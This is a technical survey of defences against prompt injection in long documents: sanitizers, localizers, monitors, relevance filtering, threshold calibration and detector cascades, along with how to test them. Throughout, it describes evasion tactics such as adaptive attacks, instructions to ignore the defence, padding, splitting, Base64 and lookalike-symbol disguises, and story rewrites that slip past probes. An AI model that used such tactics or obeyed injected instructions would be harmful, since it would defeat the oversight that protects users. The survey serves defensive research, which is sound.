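Each type of task has its own utility scale, so the numbers are comparable only within a row. On clean documents, PISanitizer deleted an average of 0.81 tokens per document and did not change utility. In attacked documents, it removed 90% of the injected tokens, and 80% of the tokens it removed were injected. At these rates, it would delete 27 tokens of a 30-token instruction, along with about seven clean tokens. Losing a few clean tokens may explain why code completion did not fully recover.

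An attack in these tests counted as successful only if the answer began with the attacker's text. Datta and colleagues criticize this kind of measure because a model may do the user's task first and follow the injected instruction afterwards. When they counted attack output anywhere in the answer, plain injected instructions succeeded 38% of the time against SecAlign, a model trained to resist them. These tests could therefore have missed some successful attacks on PISanitizer, but probably not many, since PISanitizer removed most of the injected text and almost fully restored utility.

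Geng and colleagues also used HotpotQA to test six attacks designed to evade PISanitizer. Four were handwritten and used tactics such as repeating the instruction or telling the model to ignore PISanitizer's own instruction. The other two used automated optimization to reduce attention on the injected text. Without a defence, the six attacks succeeded 35% to 82% of the time. With PISanitizer, they succeeded at most 4% of the time, and utility stayed between 0.54 and 0.58. The results support the dilemma argument, but the same researchers designed both the defence and the attacks, and a more persistent attacker might find a stronger attack.

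Very long documents could also cause PISanitizer to miss the instruction. The attention weights in each head add up to 1 over the whole input, so spreading them evenly over 10,000 tokens would give each token 0.0001, a hundredth of the threshold. This keeps ordinary text well below the threshold, but the benign tokens in a much longer document could together take enough weight from the instruction to push it below too. Attention pooling has the same weakness. The LongBench inputs are far shorter than the maximum that models now accept, so the results don't show how PISanitizer would do on a million tokens.

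### Searching only after an alarm

*PromptLocate* searches a document only after a detector has flagged it, so it misses any attack that the detector misses. It divides the text into segments, then uses a version of the DataSentinel detector retrained on fragments to find the shortest opening part of the document that appears to contain an attack. The last segment of that part should contain the instruction. Binary search takes about nine checks for 400 segments. The method removes the segment and repeats the search until the remaining text looks clean.

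Checking a growing part of the document works better than checking each segment alone, because it rejoins any instruction that was split across segments. When DataSentinel checked segments separately, the original version missed 81% of the contaminated ones and the retrained version missed 63%.

An attack may also include data for the model to use, such as a false product review to repeat, which a detector of instructions will often miss. PromptLocate looks for such data near the instructions it has found. It uses GPT-2, a small language model, to calculate

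log P(later text | earlier text) − log P(later text | earlier text and the suspected data)

A positive result means the later text is more probable without the suspected data, which suggests that the data doesn't belong in the document.

On short texts, the passages that PromptLocate identified closely matched the real injections, with similarity scores of 0.93 to 0.99 out of 1. Another test split an attack across three of a product's ten reviews. PromptLocate flagged 1% of the clean reviews and missed 2% of the malicious ones. The retrained detector, which checked each review separately, flagged 44% of the clean reviews and missed 32% of the malicious ones. Accuracy like PromptLocate's would let a website trace the attack to the accounts that posted it.

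The method did much worse on the long documents that Geng and colleagues used. It reduced the ASR of the combined attack to 5% or less, but utility on clean documents fell from 0.59 to 0.46 on HotpotQA and from 1.00 to 0.27 on a passage-finding task. Processing a clean document and answering the user took 761 seconds on average, while PISanitizer took 10 seconds.

Most of this damage comes from the detector, DataSentinel. It flagged every long document in these tests, so PromptLocate searched clean documents for text to delete. The search itself may add to the damage. If length alone triggers the detector, the shortest flagged part shows only where the text became too long, and PromptLocate will keep deleting until the rest is short enough. This would explain the lost utility and the long running time, though nobody has tested it directly.

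If localization runs only after a detector flags a document, any attack the detector misses stays in the document. Geng and colleagues combined the detector PromptGuard with AttnTrace, which traces a model's output back to the text responsible for it. PromptGuard missed most of the attacks on HotpotQA, so AttnTrace rarely ran and the attack success rate was still 56%. With DataSentinel as the detector, the attack success rate was 5%, but utility on clean documents fell to 0.40.

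PromptLocate can also fail on unfamiliar attacks in shorter text. Datta and colleagues found that attacks in BIPIA's emails succeeded 34.5% of the time with PromptLocate and 32.5% with no defence. They attribute the failure to training data that differed too much from BIPIA.

### Judging the text behind an action

AgentWatcher (Wang et al., April 2026) traces an agent's proposed action back to the text that influenced it. A second language model then judges only that text against written rules. To find the text, AgentWatcher averages the attention that each document token receives from every token of the proposed action, over all heads and layers. It then keeps the 10-token window with the highest average, plus the 150 tokens before it and the 50 after it.

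It does this three times without overlap, which gives at most 630 tokens, or about 6% of a 10,000-token document. This first step has no threshold and always selects some text, so the false alarm rate depends on the second model. If none of the three passages contains the instruction, the second model cannot catch it.

Wang and colleagues also tested the second model on the whole document, without selecting passages. On the six LongBench tasks, the attack success rate was at most 10%, compared with 6% for the full system. The largest difference was in code completion, where the rate was 10% without selection and 3% with it. Most of the protection in these tests therefore came from the second model and its rules, although selecting passages also reduces how much text that model has to read.

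If AgentWatcher's second model finds an attack, it quotes the suspected instruction, and the system can stop the agent and warn the user. AgentWatcher doesn't delete the instruction, but a developer could use the quotation to remove it and run the task again. Each check takes about eight seconds, so Wang and colleagues suggest checking only risky actions, such as running commands or using passwords. An instruction that the agent ignores usually won't trigger an alarm, which avoids needless interruptions but leaves the text in place for the next model that reads it.

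### Keeping what answers the question

Unlike the earlier methods, which try to find the attack, MINE (Phan et al., 2026) keeps only the sentences most relevant to the user's question, on the assumption that an injected instruction will usually be about something else.

MINE divides the document into sentences, merging very short ones, and represents the question and each sentence as vectors of length 1. It looks for the set of sentences *C* that maximizes

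MI(*q*, *C*) − α Var(*C*)

where *q* is the question's vector. The first term measures relevance through mutual information, which is how much one quantity reveals about another. MINE approximates it as

MI = −½ log(1 − *r*²)

where *r* is the cosine similarity between the question and the average vector of the selected sentences. With a similarity of 0.3, this term is 0.05, and with a similarity of 0.8 it is 0.51. The second term, Var, is the average squared distance between the selected sentences and their own average, so it penalizes sentences that don't fit with the others. The constant α, which Phan and colleagues set to 0.4, controls how much this penalty counts.

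Trying every possible set of sentences would take too long, so MINE starts with equal weights for all sentences and adjusts them in 20 steps to raise the total. It then keeps the sentences with the highest weights, 5 for a short context and 40 for a long one. The main model receives them in order of weight, with an instruction to answer using only this evidence.

MINE needs both the relevance term and the variance penalty. On short contexts with the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, adding the penalty to relevance cut the attack success rate from 12% to 0.5% and raised accuracy from 80% to 84%.

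On the long contexts of LC-Inj-SQuAD, the ASR was at most 3.31% for every combination of three models and five fixed attacks, and accuracy was at least 79.11%. Phan and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker who knew the algorithm and all its settings. These are the results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model on long contexts:

| Defence | Accuracy, fixed attacks | ASR, fixed attacks | Accuracy, adaptive attack | ASR, adaptive attack |
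|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 76% | 3% | 99% |
| Repeating the user's question | 70% | 25% | 59% | 40% |
| MELON | 23% | 11% | 1% | 9% |
| INDIRECT-PIA | 72% | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| MINE | 89% | 0.4% | 65% | 23% |

The adaptive attack succeeded 23.20% of the time against MINE and reduced its accuracy to 65.13%. Phan and colleagues call MINE the only usable defence under this attack, because INDIRECT-PIA and MELON had lower attack success rates but answered few questions correctly. Still, an attack that works nearly one time in four is a serious risk for an agent that can spend money. This attack was designed to get past MINE, so the comparison doesn't show how the other defences would do against an attacker who targeted them.

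On short contexts, the adaptive attack succeeded only 4.76% of the time, and accuracy was 85.45%. One likely reason for the difference is that MINE keeps 40 sentences from a long context and only 5 from a short one. In a long context, an injected sentence only has to rank in the top 40, though it is ranked against more sentences.

The benchmark suits MINE well because Phan and colleagues included a question only if a single sentence was enough to answer it. MINE could therefore discard most of the document without losing the answer. On clean short contexts, MINE lowered accuracy only from 92.51% to 92.22%. Questions that depend on evidence from many parts of a long document would be a harder test.

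### Where each method fails

Methods that look for out-of-place text have the most difficulty with an instruction on the same subject as the document. MINE can't distinguish a relevant instruction from a relevant fact. SONAR has a similar weakness, because a request to answer in German doesn't contradict a request for a translation. Datta and colleagues added the check for commands to catch such cases, but it can also delete commands the user needs.

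PISanitizer relies only on whether text attracts attention when a model tries to follow it, regardless of subject. Weaker instructions may attract less attention. On HotpotQA, a plain instruction without stock phrases succeeded 4% of the time against PISanitizer, compared with 1% for the combined attack. PISanitizer can also delete an instruction but leave injected data behind. In a test on short texts with attacks that included such data, the attack success rate fell from 75% to 0%, but utility recovered only to 0.67, compared with 0.76 without an attack.

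When a document contains legitimate instructions, a sanitizer can make the opposite error and remove text the agent needs. When Geng and colleagues used PISanitizer to clean tool outputs for an agent in AgentDojo, utility without any attack fell from 0.82 to 0.71. Of the 13 cases they examined in which cleaning had affected the result, 11 contained instructions the agent needed, such as a request to pay a bill into a particular bank account. Nothing in the text showed whether the account was legitimate. A lower threshold would make this error more common. The argument for removal depends on false alarms doing little harm, which is true only when the document contains few useful instructions.

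AgentWatcher handles this case better because its second model can consider the user's task. On AgentDojo, it reduced utility only from 0.73 to 0.71, though with a different main model. On AgentDyn, a newer set of agent tasks, it stopped every attack but had a utility of only 48.3%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that benign instructions can be hard to distinguish from malicious ones. MINE may keep a legitimate instruction if the user asks about it directly, but it is less suited to a request such as "do what the email says", which does little to indicate which sentences matter.

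Summaries are hardest for MINE. A request to summarize a report has no particular subject to match, and 40 sentences would be only a tenth of a 400-sentence paper. MINE also orders the sentences by relevance, which can break up an argument or a sequence of events. Phan and colleagues tested it on questions and agents' tool calls, not summaries. Their method of splitting sentences also assumes ordinary prose, so it may not separate an instruction from the code or table around it.

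PISanitizer and AgentWatcher left summary scores on clean documents unchanged, while PromptLocate lowered them from 0.34 to 0.29 for government reports and from 0.28 to 0.23 for news. These scores measure how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference summary, so they would hardly change if a method deleted the one sentence that gave a deadline or an exception. An application that deletes text should therefore mark each cut and keep the original so the user can check what is missing.

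## Setting thresholds, adding a second check and testing the whole

Removal and blocking both depend on a threshold, and the Gemini probes showed that one chosen on short documents can fail on long ones. Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, measured this with DeFuse, a detector for instructions that lie dormant until a later event, such as the user writing "thanks". DeFuse scores overlapping windows of 15 words and gives the document the highest window score. The tests used slices of Hillary Clinton's emails, with 500 clean and 500 attacked documents at each length:

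| Words | AUC | Clean documents flagged at a threshold of 0.5 | Recall with no false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0000 | 6.4% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 0.9999 | 30.6% | 99.2% |
| 500 | 0.9996 | 85.6% | 96.2% |
| 2,000 | 0.9978 | 100% | 96.8% |

At 2,000 words, the fixed threshold flagged every clean document, yet attacked documents still scored higher than clean ones almost every time. The last column gives recall with a separate threshold for each length, set just above the highest score of any clean document. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the thresholds were set using the test documents, and the same generator produced the test attacks and the training data.

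Szczepaniak and colleagues set a threshold to flag 5% of clean Enron emails, which are typically about 200 words long. The same threshold flagged 46% of clean Wikipedia articles (typically 979 words) and 84% of clean government reports (6,690 words). When they cropped every document to 100 words and reset the threshold, it flagged between 3.6% and 8.5% of clean documents in each of the five collections. They attribute the difference to length alone, but the type of text may also matter. Web pages of about the same typical length as the emails had a false positive rate of 18%, compared with 6% for the emails.

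### Dividing the false-alarm budget

One remedy is to make the chunk threshold stricter as the document gets longer. If an operator can tolerate a false positive rate of α per document, and the document has *N* chunks with independent errors, the rate allowed per chunk is

α(chunk) = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/*N*)

which is close to α/*N* when α is small. The cost in recall depends on how far the instruction's chunk stands out from clean ones. Suppose that clean chunk scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the malicious chunk averages 4 with the same spread. With a budget of 1% per document, the results are:

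| Chunks | Allowed FPR per chunk | Threshold | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2.33 | 95% |
| 10 | 0.10% | 3.09 | 82% |
| 40 | 0.025% | 3.48 | 70% |
| 200 | 0.005% | 3.89 | 54% |

A fixed threshold of 2.33 would keep recall at 95% but flag 87% of clean documents with 200 chunks. If the malicious chunk's score averaged 6 instead of 4, the strict threshold would still catch 98% of attacks in those documents. This may be why DeFuse lost so little recall on familiar attacks. The PromptShield detector's results are closer to those in the table. It lost half its recall at an FPR of 0.05%, which is the per-chunk budget for a document of only 20 chunks.

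Dividing the false-alarm budget across windows is too strict when errors cluster. DeFuse flagged 6.4% of clean 20-word documents, which contain two windows each. If errors were independent, it would have flagged 96% of clean 500-word documents, which contain 98 windows each, but it flagged 86%. A threshold set this way would therefore lose some recall to prevent false alarms that would not have occurred.

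The method also gives attackers a reason to pad documents. In the example above, lengthening a document from 10 chunks to 200 lowers the chance of detection from 82% to 54%, even if the instruction stays the same.

### Calibrating on each length range

Alternatively, the operator can measure document scores directly, by sorting clean documents into length ranges and picking the threshold for each range that flags the tolerable share of its documents. Because this method uses whole documents, it accounts for clustered errors automatically.

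Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, tested this for a different task, detecting text written by AI. For a new document with score *s*, they compute

*p* = (1 + the number of calibration documents scoring at least *s*) / (*m* + 1)

where *m* is the number of human-written calibration documents in the same length range. The detector flags the document if *p* is at most α. If new clean documents resemble the calibration documents, the false positive rate is at most α on average. The smallest possible *p* is 1/(*m* + 1), so a target of 0.1% needs at least 999 clean documents in every range, or the detector can never raise an alarm.

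They aimed for an FPR of 5% and compared this method with a single threshold set on 200-token passages:

| Detector and length | FPR, single threshold | FPR, calibrated by length | Recall, calibrated by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars, 10 tokens | 29.4% | 5.0% | 10.5% |
| Binoculars, 50 tokens | 16.7% | 5.0% | 21.6% |
| Binoculars, 200 tokens | 6.8% | 5.0% | 59.1% |
| Log-likelihood, 10 tokens | 1.0% | 5.0% | 3.7% |
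| Log-likelihood, 50 tokens | 3.5% | 5.0% | 9.7% |
| Log-likelihood, 200 tokens | 5.8% | 5.0% | 36.3% |

Calibrating by length corrected the false positive rate whether the single threshold had been too loose or too strict, but it could not fix the detector's low recall. Short passages are harder in this task because the evidence is spread through the text, so longer passages contain more of it. For a buried instruction, recall would instead be low in the longest range.

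Janga and Zhan propose giving no verdict on any document in a length range where recall is below a chosen minimum. A system that screens documents for an agent could treat "too long to judge" as a reason to run a second check or to restrict what the agent may do after reading the document.

The length ranges have to be narrow. When Janga and Zhan used one threshold for all lengths from 10 to 100 tokens, the FPR for Binoculars varied from 10.6% for the shortest passages to 1.4% for the longest. The FPR also differed widely between types of text. At 50 tokens, a log-likelihood threshold that was correct on average flagged 13.2% of human-written Wikipedia passages but 0.8% of news stories. An operator who reads both contracts and emails should calibrate on each separately.

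Some detectors can't be set to a chosen false positive rate (FPR). *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (Heimann, Taylor and Jacob, 2026) tested detectors on legal contracts. The prompted language models returned only a few distinct confidence values, so no threshold gave an FPR of 1%. Several small classifiers had so many scores tied near the maximum that their recall at 1% FPR was unstable.

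### How many clean documents are enough

A low FPR in a small test may be luck. If the true rate is *f*, the probability of seeing no false alarm in *n* independent clean documents is (1 − *f*)^*n*. For *f* = 0.1%, this falls below 5% at about 3,000 documents, so a test with 3,000 clean documents and no false alarms shows, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below 0.1%. In general, showing that the rate is below *f* takes about 3/*f* clean documents with no false alarms, or about 30,000 for a limit of 0.01%.

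A good detector can easily fail such a test, because a single alarm is enough. Allowing a few alarms makes the test fairer but requires more documents:

| Alarms allowed | Clean documents needed to show an FPR below 0.1% | Chance of passing if the true FPR is 0.05% | Chance of passing if it is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 31% | 92% |
| 3 | 7,750 | 46% | 99% |
| 10 | 17,000 | 76% | nearly 100% |

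The evaluator has to choose the row before running the test. The documents must be independent, so 3,000 chunks from 150 manuals don't count as 3,000 documents. The number applies separately to each length range the operator wants the guarantee to cover, so four ranges need at least 12,000 documents.

Heimann and colleagues' results show why a count of zero false positives needs careful interpretation. Eleven detectors that score contracts in chunks flagged anywhere from none to all of the clean contracts. The smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the 1,193 clean contracts in two collections, but its true false-positive rate could still be 0.25%. It also ranked attacked contracts above their clean originals only about half the time, which is no better than chance.

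A threshold's results on the documents used to choose it can't prove that it will work on others. *SearchInject* (2026), a defence for AI search, uses a threshold with a false alarm rate of 0.498% on calibration data, just under its limit of 0.5%. The paper notes that this result does not guarantee that the rate will stay within the limit on new samples. The threshold was chosen to fit the calibration data, so the rate on other documents could well be higher.

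*IdeaLens* (2026), a detector of AI-generated ideas in long texts, follows a stricter routine. Its thresholds come from 80,000 human-written documents, with 10,000 in each of eight formats. The developers set a threshold only where they expect at least 25 false alarms in the calibration data, so the lowest false-alarm rate they can target is 0.03% overall and 0.25% within one format. They then report the actual rate in each evaluation. The same routine would suit injection detectors, with length ranges in place of formats.

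### Two thresholds and a second detector

A cascade can recover some of the recall lost to a stricter threshold by sending doubtful documents to a second detector that uses more compute than the first. The first detector has two thresholds. It clears documents that score at or below the lower one and flags those that score at or above the upper one. The second detector classifies everything in between.

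Kramár and colleagues built such a cascade from their rolling-window probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they prompted to classify the user's request. The task was again detecting help with cyberattacks, not injected instructions. To find the best thresholds, they started with a system that sends every prompt to Flash, then gradually let the probe clear the lowest-scoring prompts and flag the highest-scoring ones instead. These two groups don't overlap, so the total change in error is the sum of the changes from each. The search can therefore proceed separately at each end of the score range, always taking the step that avoids calls to Flash with the smallest increase in error. Some steps reduce the error, because the probe is sometimes right where Flash is wrong.

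On a weighted error measure, Flash alone scored 2.04% and the probe alone 2.64%. A cascade that used the probe first and deferred about 8% of prompts to Flash had a lower error than either, at about one fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on everything. Beyond a certain point, deferring more prompts raised the error again. Most of the error bars overlap, so the cascade's advantage over Flash is uncertain. The comparison also slightly favours the cascade because it plots the test results of many threshold pairs.

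The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. An appendix gives the deferred share as about 3%. Deferring 8% of prompts should cost about a twelfth as much as running Flash on all of them, unless the deferred prompts are much shorter than average.

The second detector may also miss more attacks when prompts are long. Flash missed 9% of attacks in short prompts and 6% in prompts of nearly a million tokens, but the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 11% in the short prompts and 55% in the long ones. Giving the second detector only the suspicious passage and its surroundings, as AgentWatcher does, would reduce the effect of length.

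McKenzie and colleagues also found that a probe and a language model make partly different mistakes. They sent the prompts closest to the probe's median score to a language model and averaged the two scores. Sending 40% of prompts to a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama worked as well as using that Llama alone on every prompt, though no combination beat their strongest model, which had 70 billion parameters.

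Their selection rule would not work for rare attacks. Half of their test prompts were positive, so the median score was near the boundary between the two classes. If only 10 documents in 100,000 contain an instruction, the document with the median score is an ordinary clean one, and the doubtful cases are all near the top of the score range.

### RAPIDS, a cascade for résumés

*RAPIDS* (Augey, Levy and Akdemir, ACL 2026 industry track) describes a cascade, developed at the job site Indeed, for detecting instructions hidden in résumés. The researchers started with 737 instructions found in real résumés and about 40 written by hand, then used GPT-4.1-mini to expand these into 10,000. They inserted the instructions at random positions in real résumés, sometimes in the middle of a word, and disguised most of them, for example by replacing letters with lookalike symbols.

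Discarding the longest tenth left 18,004 résumés, half of them containing an attack. A quarter of these formed the final test set, which included disguises absent from training, such as Base64 encoding. A second test set contained 1,945 unaltered résumés from Indeed's traffic, 168 of which had instructions planted by real applicants.

The first stage is Sentinel-v2, a detector with about 600 million parameters. Fine-tuning raised the share of synthetic attacks it caught from 2% to 95%. The cascade uses a lower threshold, which catches 99% of them. Résumés that score below this threshold are cleared, and the rest go to GPT-5-mini, which makes the final decision.

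These are the results on the real résumés, with counts worked out from the published precision and recall:

| System | Attacks missed, of 168 | Clean résumés flagged, of 1,777 | Model fees per million résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-v2, default threshold | 19 | 10 | none |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 7 | $389 |
| RAPIDS | 3 | 3 | $13.70 |

The first stage forwarded only 3.5% of clean résumés, which reduced the average time per résumé from 2.4 seconds to 0.12. RAPIDS had a recall of 98.2% and an FPR of 0.17%. With so few errors, the differences in recall and FPR between RAPIDS and GPT-5-mini alone could be due to chance, but the time saving is clear.

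The 19 attacks that Sentinel-v2 missed at its default threshold were short, undisguised sentences. Augey and colleagues explain that the surrounding résumé diluted them and that their wording differed from the longer, more formulaic training examples. The lower threshold caught most of them but raised more false alarms. The second stage can remove those false alarms, which is the main reason to combine a permissive first threshold with a cascade.

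Recall would probably be lower on attacks in general. A language model preselected the résumés for the real test set, so the set is likely to lack attacks that such models overlook. Augey and colleagues also left out padding attacks, arguing that a simple length limit can detect them. A length limit is reasonable for résumés, which are normally short, but it could also flag a legitimate 100-page contract. The RAPIDS results are therefore weak evidence about long documents, though they are good evidence for the cascade design.

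### A full example

Suppose 100,000 documents of 20 chunks each pass through a detector, and 10 of the documents contain an injected instruction. The detector wrongly flags 0.1% of clean chunks, so it flags 1 − 0.999^20, or about 2%, of clean documents. It catches 95% of attacks. A second check runs only on the flagged documents, confirms 90% of the real attacks and wrongly confirms 5% of the false alarms.

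| | Clean documents | Attacked documents |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 99,990 | 10 |
| Flagged by the first detector | about 2,000 | 9.5 |
| Confirmed by the second check | about 100 | 8.55 |

Together, the two stages have a recall of 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% and an FPR of 0.1%. About 8% of the final alarms are real, compared with 0.5% after the first stage. The second check runs on 2% of the documents, so a check that costs 50 times as much per document as the first detector would only double the total cost.

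The operator could instead reach an FPR of 0.1% with the first detector alone, by letting only 0.005% of clean chunks raise an alarm. If chunk scores follow normal distributions as in the earlier example, recall would fall from 95% to about 80%. The cascade's recall is therefore only 5 or 6 points higher than the single detector's, and that advantage depends on the second check being as accurate as assumed.

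As with PromptLocate, an attack that the first stage misses is lost, so the cascade's recall can't exceed that of its first stage. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026) makes the same point about software that scans websites for security flaws. A developer should therefore loosen the first threshold until the first stage flags nearly all attacks, as Augey and colleagues did, and rely on the second stage to reject false alarms.

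### When both stages make the same mistakes

Multiplying the rates is valid only if the two stages make independent errors. *Agentic Security* (2026), a study of AI tools for finding security flaws, models the dependence with a number ρ. When the first stage has made a mistake, the second repeats it with probability ρ and otherwise judges independently. In the example, the second check would then confirm a share ρ + (1 − ρ) × 5% of the 2,000 false alarms:

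| ρ | False alarms after both stages |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 10% | 290 |
| 30% | 670 |
| 100% | 2,000 |

Even a small overlap nearly triples the number of false alarms. Some overlap is likely, because the clean documents that the first stage passes on are the ones that most resemble attacks, such as security articles and manuals full of commands. A second check that wrongly flags 5% of ordinary documents will probably flag a larger share of these.

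Recall depends less on how much the two stages' errors overlap. Both stages have to flag an attack for the system to catch it, so the combined recall must be between 85%, if they miss entirely different attacks, and 90%, if the second stage also misses everything the first one does. It can be lower in practice if the attacks that reach the system are harder to detect than those used to measure each stage's recall.

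*Agentic Security* warns that two prompts to the same model are effectively one detector with a longer delay, and that models from one family tend to fail on the same inputs. Yet Heimann and colleagues had good results with two models from one family. Claude Haiku 4.5 read every contract, and Claude Opus 4.8 checked only those that Haiku flagged. Haiku wrongly flagged 80% of contracts containing a harmless instruction addressed to an AI system, and Opus rejected all these false alarms. The cascade kept Haiku's recall of 90% and cost less than a sixth as much as running Opus on every contract.

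The cascade also raised no false alarms on clean contracts, but the sample may have been small. Haiku's published false positive rates (FPRs) of 1.67% and 5% on the two collections correspond to one and three contracts out of 60. If the tests of Opus also used 60 contracts per collection, its true FPR could be nearly 5% on the collection where it raised no false alarms.

A second check can also make different mistakes from the first because it has different information, such as the user's request or the text around the flagged passage. It still reads the suspected attack, so the developer has to test whether the instruction can make the check answer "clean".

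### Testing the complete system

Evaluators should fix every threshold on other documents before the test begins. They should then test the same instruction in the same document at several lengths and positions. For example, they could take 200 real documents of at least 50,000 tokens, cut each to 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 50,000 tokens, and make five attacked versions at each length, with the instruction at the start, the end or one of three points between. That gives 4,000 attacked versions and 800 clean ones for comparison. They must apply the same threshold to every version, or the same rule for adjusting the threshold to length.

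Shortening real documents avoids a weakness of LC-Inj-SQuAD, the matched benchmark from Phan and colleagues, in which a language model wrote most of the added text. The long documents that Liu and colleagues released with LongPIBench could supply some of the material. Versions of the same document are not independent, so the sample size at each combination of length and position is 200. If the detector catches 180 of them, its true recall for that combination could be from about 85% to 94%.

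The effect of the malicious instruction's position needs to be tested in full-length documents. Szczepaniak and colleagues found almost no difference between five positions, with recall of 98.6% to 99.2% and no false alarms, but their documents were only 100 words long.

Each attacked document also needs a version with a harmless insertion of the same length. Heimann and colleagues did this for contracts. In one collection, the Horizon-Labs detector scored contracts with an attack above their clean originals 90% of the time, and contracts with a harmless insertion above their clean originals 83% of the time. Much of its apparent success therefore came from detecting added text, whether or not that text was malicious.

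They also scored each instruction alone to distinguish dilution from a failure to recognize the attack. ProtectAI's first detector flagged three of four plainly worded instructions on their own, but only 2% of the contracts that contained those three. It read the contracts in chunks of 512 tokens, so splitting the document had not prevented dilution. When the instructions imitated the language of a contract, most detectors missed most of them even in isolation. Changing the chunk size or pooling rule could not fix that.

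The clean documents should include hard negatives, as *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) recommends, and the false positive rate on these should be reported separately.

The test should also include document types and attack styles absent from training. When Heimann and colleagues changed only the subject of the injected instructions, from service levels to confidentiality, the AUC of three detectors changed by 0.13 to 0.40. Szczepaniak and colleagues withheld 30% of the sentence patterns, triggers and commands from training. In documents of only 100 words, DeFuse then detected 88% of attacks built from the withheld parts, at an FPR of 4.7%. At a threshold with no false alarms, its recall averaged 35% and varied widely between repetitions.

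Finally, the test needs attackers who know the defence and can try again after a failure. When Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite harmful requests as stories, the miss rate rose from 9% to 42% for their probe and from 9% to 21% for Flash. A cascade of the two is exposed to both weaknesses, because a prompt that the probe confidently clears never reaches Flash.

In the same study, an attacker who made ten fresh attempts succeeded more often than one who revised a single attempt over ten rounds. Evaluators should therefore report how many attempts the attacker was allowed alongside the success rate. An attack that works 5% of the time has a 64% chance of working at least once in 20 independent attempts. An attempt should count as a success only if it evades the detector and the model still follows the instruction, since rewriting an attack can make it harmless. For injected instructions,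 evaluators should also let the attacker choose the position, add padding and split the text.

Several patterns in the results point to particular faults:

| Sign of a bad result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The FPR climbs with length | One threshold applied to the highest of more and more scores |
| Recall falls with length while the FPR stays flat | Dilution, or a threshold that becomes stricter with length |
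| Recall depends on position | Truncation, cuts at chunk boundaries, or training attacks that were always in the same place |
| Harmless insertions raise the score almost as much as attacks | Sensitivity to edits |
| Recall drops when the wording or subject changes | Memorized phrases |
| The AUC is high but recall is poor at the tolerable FPR | Tied scores, or clean documents among the highest scores |
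| The second check confirms far more false alarms than expected | Errors shared with the first stage |

Some faults appear only after release, when documents and attacks change. Augey and colleagues recommend sending a random sample of the résumés that the first stage clears to the second stage. This can reveal a new kind of attack, but it works slowly when attacks are rare. They estimate that at least one résumé in 10,000 contains an instruction. At that rate, if the first stage began to miss half of the attacks, checking 1% of the cleared résumés would reveal about one missed attack for every two million résumés screened. An operator would notice the failure much sooner by regularly inserting known instructions into copies of recent documents and measuring how many the system still catches.
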